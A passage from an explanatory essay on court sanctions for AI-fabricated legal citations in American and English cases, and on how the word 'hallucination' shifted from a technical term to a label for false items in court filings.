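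The counts for recent quarters will still grow, because decisions reach the list late. Subtracting the last three quarters from the total of 2,334 leaves 1,406 decisions from March 2026 or earlier. A copy of the database from April 25 had only 1,352 entries, so Charlotin added at least 54 of those decisions after that date. The third quarter is 59 cases below the second, and late additions could close much of that gap. They are less likely to explain the low count for the fourth quarter, which at its current pace would end at about 200.

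The fall also followed a very high peak. Only 944 of the 2,334 decisions are from before 2026, so even the third quarter of 2026 had far more decisions than an average quarter of 2025.

None of these figures shows how often AI-assisted filings contain fabricated citations, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepare with AI. If that number is rising quickly, a flat count of bad filings would mean that the tools or their users are improving. Charlotin's judgment that the cases are few also depends on that number. The count itself is uncertain because it includes only errors that a court noticed. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Oliver Roberts that would improve the count a little by requiring American courts to report every AI-related sanction to the federal courts' administrative office.

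The errors may have become harder to see, which is the most serious objection to the good news. A search exposes an invented case in a minute, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the claim it is cited for. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations, or false statements of law, attributed to real cases. A federal government lawyer's brief in *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) contained fabricated quotations and misrepresented holdings, which the opposing side pointed out.

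The shift was far from complete in late 2025. Charlotin marked at least one item as fabricated in 39 of the same 50 entries from November. But that count would also be high if judges mostly caught errors that are easy to spot. Charlotin is probably right that models invent fewer cases than they did. His data cannot show whether they misstate real ones less often, because a misstatement that the court misses produces no entry.

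Tests of the research products sold to lawyers would be better evidence, but the one usually cited dates from 2024. Magesh and colleagues put a representative set of legal questions to several products that year and published the results in 2025. The specialized tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. The errors included misunderstood holdings, a party's rejected argument presented as the court's ruling, and confusion about which court binds which. In *LNU v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, called these the most recent independent data it knew of and acknowledged that the rates may have fallen. The results are too old to establish the error rate of a current product, but they did refute some advertising. Charlotin has tracked vendors' promises about false output and found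 that most vendors overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (beSpacific, 2026).

### What raises a penalty

As of October 2026, the largest American penalty of this kind against lawyers in the database came from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family's fight over an Oregon winery. Over five months, the plaintiffs' side filed three briefs with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026). Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", as quoted in the ABA Journal. He also found that the plaintiffs and their lawyers had not been adequately candid or apologetic. At one point they deleted the fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law those cases were supposed to support. Clarke regarded this as a coverup,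 according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026).

The judge dismissed the case in December 2025 and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. In March 2026 he added $94,704.38 for the other side's costs and fees, as Mealey's reported in *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). A local lawyer had to pay 15% of that, about $14,200, for not taking a meaningful part in a case that listed him as counsel. Most of the well-known total of about $110,000 is therefore compensation, which depends on how much work the opponents had to do. The total in *Mata* was much lower, partly because Avianca had not asked for its fees.

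Another federal judge in Oregon imposed no sanction in a trademark case that same December. The lawyer had taken responsibility, and the plaintiff's side had waived the related fees and promised to educate others, according to Mealey's *Attorney's Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025).

*Fletcher v. Experian*, Elrod's case, began as an appeal against a trial judge's order that a Texas law firm pay about $33,000 in sanctions for suing without a minimal investigation. The appeals court set that order aside. But one of the firm's lawyers, Heather Hersh, had filed a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. One of the quotations was a concession the opponent had never made.

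When the court asked for an explanation, Hersh said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the free legal websites she named and found none of the quotations in the summaries of the cases in her brief. Two other sources she named were AI products. She admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. She then said it had only helped organize her arguments, but the judges did not believe her. They fined her $2,500. Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

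The opening brief in *LNU v. Blanche*, an asylum case from California, cited two nonexistent decisions, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". The government's lawyers did not flag them. Shortly before the hearing, William Rounds, who was to argue the case, noticed the problem, and his colleague Mike Sethi, who had signed the brief, asked the court to correct two "typographical errors". Sethi offered the real cases *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder* as replacements. Both have different page numbers from the invented citations, *Lai* also has a different year, and neither supports the main point for which the brief had cited the invented case. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was "possible". It then emerged that law graduates without a license had written the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases in it.

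Months after the clients won their appeal, the judges suspended both lawyers from practice before the court for six months and fined them $2,500 each. The lawyers also had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the presiding judge in every pending case. The Ninth Circuit attributed the severity of the sanctions to the "repeated failure of candor" and wrote that lesser ones might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the use of AI when they first asked to correct the brief. A lawyer who finds such an error must tell the court at once what kind of error it is and where it came from, and can't simply replace a fake case with a real one without saying so.

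Candor is only a limited defense for lawyers. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), Steven Howe, a lawyer with 40 years of practice and no disciplinary record, was representing a drug defendant at public expense. He had drafted his briefs with CoCounsel, an AI product on Westlaw, and the judges became suspicious when they saw the file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". Every case in the briefs was real, but three quotations were not, and the main brief said that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington* when it had upheld it.

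Howe admitted everything in his first response, and the judges thanked him for it. They still refused him any pay for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline, but they did not fine him. They based the penalties more on the harm done than on dishonesty. The court had spent time investigating, and Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Howe had trusted a product from an established legal publisher, which is a better excuse than Schwartz had for trusting ChatGPT, but the court gave it no weight.

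Federal appeals courts can discipline lawyers for "conduct unbecoming" a member of their bar, and signing a brief without reading the cases it cites is enough. These appeals courts therefore did not have to find subjective bad faith, as Castel did in *Mata*. The lawyer's state of mind affects the size of the penalty. This seems more sensible than straining to find bad faith when a lawyer has signed carelessly.

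Fines have not grown much since 2023, but professional penalties have become more severe. Vaquill calculated a median of $3,000 for the American lawyers' cases in which the database gives a sum. In June 2026, in a Mississippi dispute in which both sides had cited invented cases, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from her district for two years, the law firm Steptoe reports. Courts also weigh repetition heavily. In April, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who kept citing fake cases after promising not to do so again, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

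The penalty still depends partly on which judges hear the case. One Seventh Circuit judge said a brief in a bankruptcy appeal contained "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even invented citations, but the majority only urged the lawyer to take care. Judge Hamilton dissented, wanting sanctions like those the court had imposed in other recent cases, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

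### England

English judges can threaten a heavier penalty, prison for contempt of court. In *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), the High Court considered the conduct of a junior barrister who had cited five nonexistent cases while representing a homeless client. She denied using AI, and the judges did not accept her account of where the cases came from. They held that her conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings but did not start them, partly because she was so inexperienced. They referred her to her regulator and warned other lawyers not to treat this leniency as a precedent.

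Fabricated citations kept appearing after the warning. The barrister Matthew Lee's list of British cases reached 100, including suspected and confirmed ones, in October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). A few days later the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an invented precedent in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two senior judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory", according to the passage quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a guest post on an Irish political blog. The same report attributes most such errors in Britain to people without lawyers, often in employment tribunals.

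The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. Not all of them involve citations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that in one, a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to write the statement of a victim's mother and asked for the most "tear-jerking" version.

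### Certificates, fines and checking tools

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit drafted a rule that would have required everyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output for accuracy. Many of the thirteen public comments objected that lawyers already had to submit accurate papers, and the court dropped the rule and posted a reminder on its website. In *Fletcher*, Elrod defended that choice, writing that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases, but she also complained that the problem showed no sign of abating.

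A certificate is meant to make the signer stop and think, but the objection is that a signature already certifies the contents, and someone who signs without reading will sign a certificate the same way. LoDuca signed his brief in *Mata* under penalty of perjury. The Ninth Circuit applied the idea more narrowly, requiring a sworn AI statement only from Sethi's firm, for two years. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports that a 2026 amendment to one state's court rules does not mention AI and requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". That wording also covers errors people make without AI.

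Pfefferkorn suggested going further by requiring a declaration from every lawyer in every case and training on AI research tools. She expected some lawyers to certify that AI is unreliable and then file a brief containing AI errors anyway. Her description of overworked lawyers in tiny firms also gives reason to doubt that heavier fines would do much. Fines deter people who know they are taking a risk, and many of the lawyers in her sample had not understood that the tools could be wrong. Most of the list consists of litigants who cannot afford a lawyer, and neither professional training nor the threat of suspension applies to them.

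Checking software could help both groups, and it fits Charlotin's view that the problem is mostly technical. A program can check whether a citation leads to the named case and whether the quoted words appear in it, which would have caught "Varghese", "Eduardo" and Howe's three quotations before anyone filed them. Checking automatically whether a case supports the argument is much harder, so the software is best at catching the errors that already seem to be declining. It can even encourage superficial fixes. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer corrected an AI-revised brief by removing the quotation marks from invented quotations but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. A program that compares quotations with their sources would have passed the new version.

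*Lawyer Ex Machina*, by Shay Elbaum, also lists a proposal to make everyone attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. Judge Castel tried something similar in *Mata* and received six invented opinions. The Sixth Circuit addressed that problem in *Farris* by ordering Howe to supply each authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, but most people without a subscription could not meet that requirement. The judges in these cases keep returning to an older remedy for lawyers, which is to read every case before citing it.

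## How the court cases changed the meaning of "hallucination"

Charlotin called his database *AI Hallucination Cases*, but neither of the two best-known decisions on chatbot falsehoods contains the word "hallucination". In *Mata*, Castel called the invented cases "fake", "bogus" and "non-existent". In *Moffatt*, Rivers quoted the airline's phrase, "misleading words", and otherwise used the legal term, negligent misrepresentation. Researchers had already been using "hallucination" for years, but in a sense that did not clearly cover an invented case like "Varghese".

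### The technical sense

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to research on images, where it had a positive sense and meant filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a picture. The head of lexicography at Dictionary.com says the word was in use in computer science by 1971, according to Reed Smith's *‘Hallucinate’ is Dictionary.com’s word of the year* (2023). People working on machine translation later used it for a fault. The first definition collected in *AI Hallucinations* (2024), from 2017, describes translations that read fluently but have nothing to do with the original sentence.

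In research on automatic summaries, "hallucination" described a summary's relation to its source, not anyone's state of mind. It covered anything the original document did not support, even if it was true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One program's summary mentioned the "2016" election, and the human-written summary included the same year. The year was right, but the article did not give it, so they classed it as a hallucination in both summaries.

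Maynez and colleagues had people check summaries of 500 articles, and more than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations. Over 90% of the additions from outside the article were false as well as unsupported.

Ji and colleagues gave the standard definition as output that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They called a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicted the source and extrinsic if the source neither supported nor contradicted it. Both kinds require a source. Schwartz gave ChatGPT no document to translate or summarize, so "Varghese" could be unfaithful only to the world at large. Ji and colleagues noted that research on question answering was already treating world knowledge as the source, though it had no standard definition yet. The shift from "unsupported by this document" to simply "false" therefore began among researchers, before ChatGPT existed.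 A medical article published in February 2023, before Avianca's lawyers had questioned any citation, already had the title *Artificial hallucinations in ChatGPT*. It appears in the bibliography of Shao (2025), *New sources of inaccuracy?*

### Courts and dictionaries adopt the word

On May 30, 2023, five days after Schwartz admitted where his cases had come from, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas issued a standing order on AI. It required lawyers appearing before him to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. He was the first judge to issue such an order, according to *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* The order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, describes chatbots as "prone to hallucinations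 and bias" and explains what it means by hallucinations: "they make stuff up—even quotes and citations."

Starr did not mention Schwartz, but the trade press immediately connected his order to the *Mata* brief. Legal Dive covered both in one article, which explained "hallucinations" to its readers. Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, of the same Texas court, later used Starr's explanation nearly word for word in his own certification requirement, which Yeary (2026) quotes.

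Chief Justice John Roberts was the most prominent judge to use the word that year. In his year-end report on the federal courts, he wrote of "a shortcoming known as 'hallucination'" that had made headlines when lawyers cited nonexistent cases (quoted in Nover, *Courting AI opportunities and hallucinations*). Roberts almost certainly had *Mata* in mind, though the quoted passage does not name it.

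Cambridge Dictionary chose "hallucinate" as its word of the year for 2023 and added a new sense, in which an artificial intelligence that hallucinates "produces false information". The University of Cambridge (2023) announcement gave two examples of harm: a US law firm whose use of ChatGPT led it to cite fictitious cases in court, and an error about the James Webb Space Telescope in a Google promotional video. This is good evidence that the case had become a standard illustration of the word, but weaker evidence that it influenced the choice. Dictionary.com picked the same word that year, and its head of lexicography attributed the choice to AI's growing effect on daily life and language.

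Dictionary.com defines the verb as producing false information "contrary to the intent of the user" and presenting it as fact, according to Smithsonian magazine's *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023* (2023). Neither dictionary requires a source text. Under their definitions, the correct "2016" in the Goldsmith summary would no longer count as a hallucination, and almost any wrong answer from an AI would.

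State appeals courts addressed the subject later. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), a California court fined a lawyer $10,000 for briefs full of fabricated quotations and citations. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions* (2025) calls it the state's first published opinion on AI "hallucinations" in court filings. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeals court explained that generative AI may produce incorrect information because of a model's erroneous assumptions or biases in its training data. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, which summarizes the decision, includes citations to nonexistent cases among "so-called hallucinations".

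### From the software to the filing

Starr and Roberts used "hallucination" for something the software did. In legal writing, the word now often means a false item in a court filing. Charlotin's table has a column headed "Nature of Hallucination", where the entry for an Israeli small-claims case reads "Two Fabricated Citations". Ropes & Gray, a law firm, counts "14 hallucinated citations and quotations" in *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case from October 2025.

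This is less new than it looks, because Maynez and colleagues had also marked individual words in a summary as hallucinations. But they could compare the program's output with its source, while a judge usually has only the filing and may not know whether AI was involved. In September 2024, Spain's Constitutional Court reprimanded a lawyer who had cited 19 of its decisions, none of them real. The court thought they might have come from AI, disorganized use of a database or plain invention, but considered the origin irrelevant because the lawyer had a duty to check. Charlotin nonetheless describes them under "Hallucination Details", so the list of AI hallucinations may include citations that the lawyer made up.

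The word has also come to cover errors in the use of real documents. From the beginning, Starr's explanation covered quotations. Charlotin applies the word to false quotations from the complaint in *Mortazavi v. Booz Allen Hamilton* (2024), which made the complaint appear to contain allegations that were not there. Lexis's current classification, discussed below, includes made-up holdings attributed to real cases.

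Lawyers made mistakes of this kind long before they had chatbots. Castel cites *United States v. Fernandez*, a 2013 appeal in which a lawyer used ellipses so freely that they misrepresented a court's holding. The judges admonished the lawyer but imposed no sanction. Thad Guyer, a lawyer facing sanctions in Virginia over AI errors, argued that before ChatGPT, misquotation rarely led anyone to mention Rule 11. Above the Law's *Latest GPT ‘Fake Case’ Kerfuffle* reports that two of his citations looked invented but were real cases with the wrong details. He had also attributed the phrase "make a mockery of the law" to a Supreme Court decision, *Bostock v. Clayton County*, when the AI had taken "mockery" from other cases cited there. Above the Law agreed that if a junior lawyer had pasted in the wrong citation, the court would have moved on.

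Guyer had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Fernandez* supports him. The comparison is reasonable for one or two errors, but it is much harder to imagine a person's careless pasting producing the 16 fabricated quotations in Hersh's reply brief in *Fletcher*.

This wider use brings the word closer to its old technical meaning. If a research product retrieves a real decision and then misstates its holding, the output contradicts a source document. That is an intrinsic hallucination under the 2022 definition, and a clearer example than "Varghese".

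Extending the term to *Moffatt* is harder to defend. Shao's essay lists the case among the consequences of AI hallucinations, which it defines as plausible falsehoods from tools like ChatGPT and attributes to next-word prediction. Nobody has shown that Air Canada's chatbot worked that way. If its answer was a stock reply, Air Canada could have fixed it by editing one paragraph, and the label misleads readers about the cause. The label also makes the decision look like a precedent on language models, which it may not be.

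Most of the evidence that the court cases caused these changes is circumstantial, though Cambridge's example, Roberts's report and Kacsmaryk's reuse of Starr's wording are documented. Nobody can have learned the word from *Mata* itself, although other courts had cited it 289 times by June 2026, by Lexis's count. Researchers had also been getting less careful with the term for their own reasons. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), the share of papers that define it has fallen steadily since 2021, and there is still no consensus definition. ChatGPT's popularity would probably have put the broad sense in dictionaries even if Schwartz had never used it for legal research. The use of "hallucination" for an item in a signed document is the change most likely to have come from the courts, because judges and the people tracking their decisions had to count and classify such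 items.

### Objections and rival terms

The most common objection to the word "hallucination" is that it means a false perception, and a language model does not perceive anything. The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater make this objection in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, using the type of error in *Mata* as their example. When Macbeth sees a dagger in the air, they write, his normally reliable eyesight has failed him. But ChatGPT only produces humanlike text, so nothing has failed when that text is false. They prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

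Schwartz had reached much the same view a year earlier. In his June 2023 declaration, he wrote that ChatGPT had been responding to prompts "without regard for the truth of the answers it was providing".

This is a persuasive account of how the software works, because the same process of prediction produces both real and invented citations. For the same reason, the word "bullshit" would be of little use to a judge. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that a chatbot is bullshitting even when its output is true, but a court needs a term that applies to an invented case like "Varghese" and not to a genuine one.

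*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports that other critics think "hallucination" makes the problem sound like an amusing quirk when it should be called an error. A related worry is about blame. When the dictionary announced its choice, Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, observed that the word makes the AI, not the user, the one "hallucinating". Hicks, Humphries and Slater warn that attributing agency to a program may shift responsibility away from its users and programmers. Roberts, for example, wrote that hallucination "caused the lawyers using the application to submit briefs" with nonexistent cases, but the lawyers submitted those briefs because they had not read the cases.

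There is little sign that the word has made judges more lenient. Starr's order, which introduced it, also holds lawyers responsible under Rule 11 for everything they sign, whether or not AI drafted it. The court in *Noland* treated reliance on nonexistent authorities as a breach of the lawyer's duties of candor and competence. The objection is stronger outside court, where a reader may learn that "the AI hallucinated" without asking who checked its work.

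Many judges use plainer words. UNC Law Library finds that courts commonly distinguish a "fake case" from a "fake quote from a real case". "Fake" and "nonexistent" describe the citation without implying anything about where it came from. "Fabricated" is less neutral. Castel applied it to the software when he wrote that ChatGPT "fabricated the cited cases", but a lawyer accused of filing "fabricated" cases may sound like a forger, which Castel did not find Schwartz to be.

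Academic critics have proposed "confabulation", the psychological term for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) names Smith and colleagues among its supporters. Gunkel and Coghlan pointed out in 2025 that "confabulation" and "bullshit" also compare the model to a human mind. They don't object to metaphors, but consider "hallucinate" and "confabulation" better ones than "bullshit". In *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject all three terms, arguing that the human mind is the wrong thing to compare a chatbot with.

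Switching to "confabulation" would not end the confusion, because researchers have begun to redefine that word too. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* keeps "hallucination" as the general term and divides it into two types. A "confabulation" is an error the model makes however the question is worded, and a "semantic illusion" is one it makes only for some wordings.

The best argument for keeping "hallucination" is that it names a distinct kind of failure. Shao points out that a false statement by a model involves no belief and no intent to deceive, so measures designed for people who lie or make mistakes may not work on it. This argument is convincing for an invented case complete with judges and a docket number, which people rarely produced by accident, but less so for a misstated holding, which looks the same whether a person or a model wrote it. The word is also familiar. Thomson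 Reuters, which owns Westlaw, used it in the title of its guidance for courts, *Hallucinations Report 2026* (2026), even though a footnote cites a paper called *Machine Bullshit*.

### The labels on Westlaw and Lexis

The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis avoid the word "hallucination" in the notices they put on court decisions. They needed wording quickly in June 2023, because Castel had attached the fake "Varghese" opinion to his ruling. According to UNC Law Library, both services at first loaded the opinion's full text and turned its citations into links, some of which led to other fake cases. Within days they added disclaimers and replaced the text with an image that had no links and couldn't be searched.

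Westlaw and Lexis both revised their notices in the spring of 2026. The Westlaw notice warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and adds that they are not attributable to the court. The Lexis notice refers to "unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and does not mention AI. In early June, 797 decisions on Westlaw had the Westlaw warning, and 889 on Lexis had the older Lexis notice.

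Westlaw's editors probably made their choice because they wanted to claim only what they could establish. An editor can discover that a citation matches no source, but usually cannot tell whether a chatbot, a bad database search or a dishonest lawyer produced it. Embarrassment about AI is an unlikely reason, given the title of the report by Westlaw's owner. For the 19 Spanish decisions, Lexis's wording would be more accurate than Charlotin's.

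The term is too weak for "Varghese", which is known to be fake, and it does not fit misstated holdings, where the citation is correct and only the description of the case is false. Lexis plans to add an explanation of each problem that readers can click through to. Its representative listed four kinds: a fictional citation, a fictional case name attached to a real but unrelated citation, a fictional quote from a real case, and a fictional holding attributed to a real case. All four descriptions use the word "fictional", and a reader can check each kind against the law reports without knowing what software the lawyer used.
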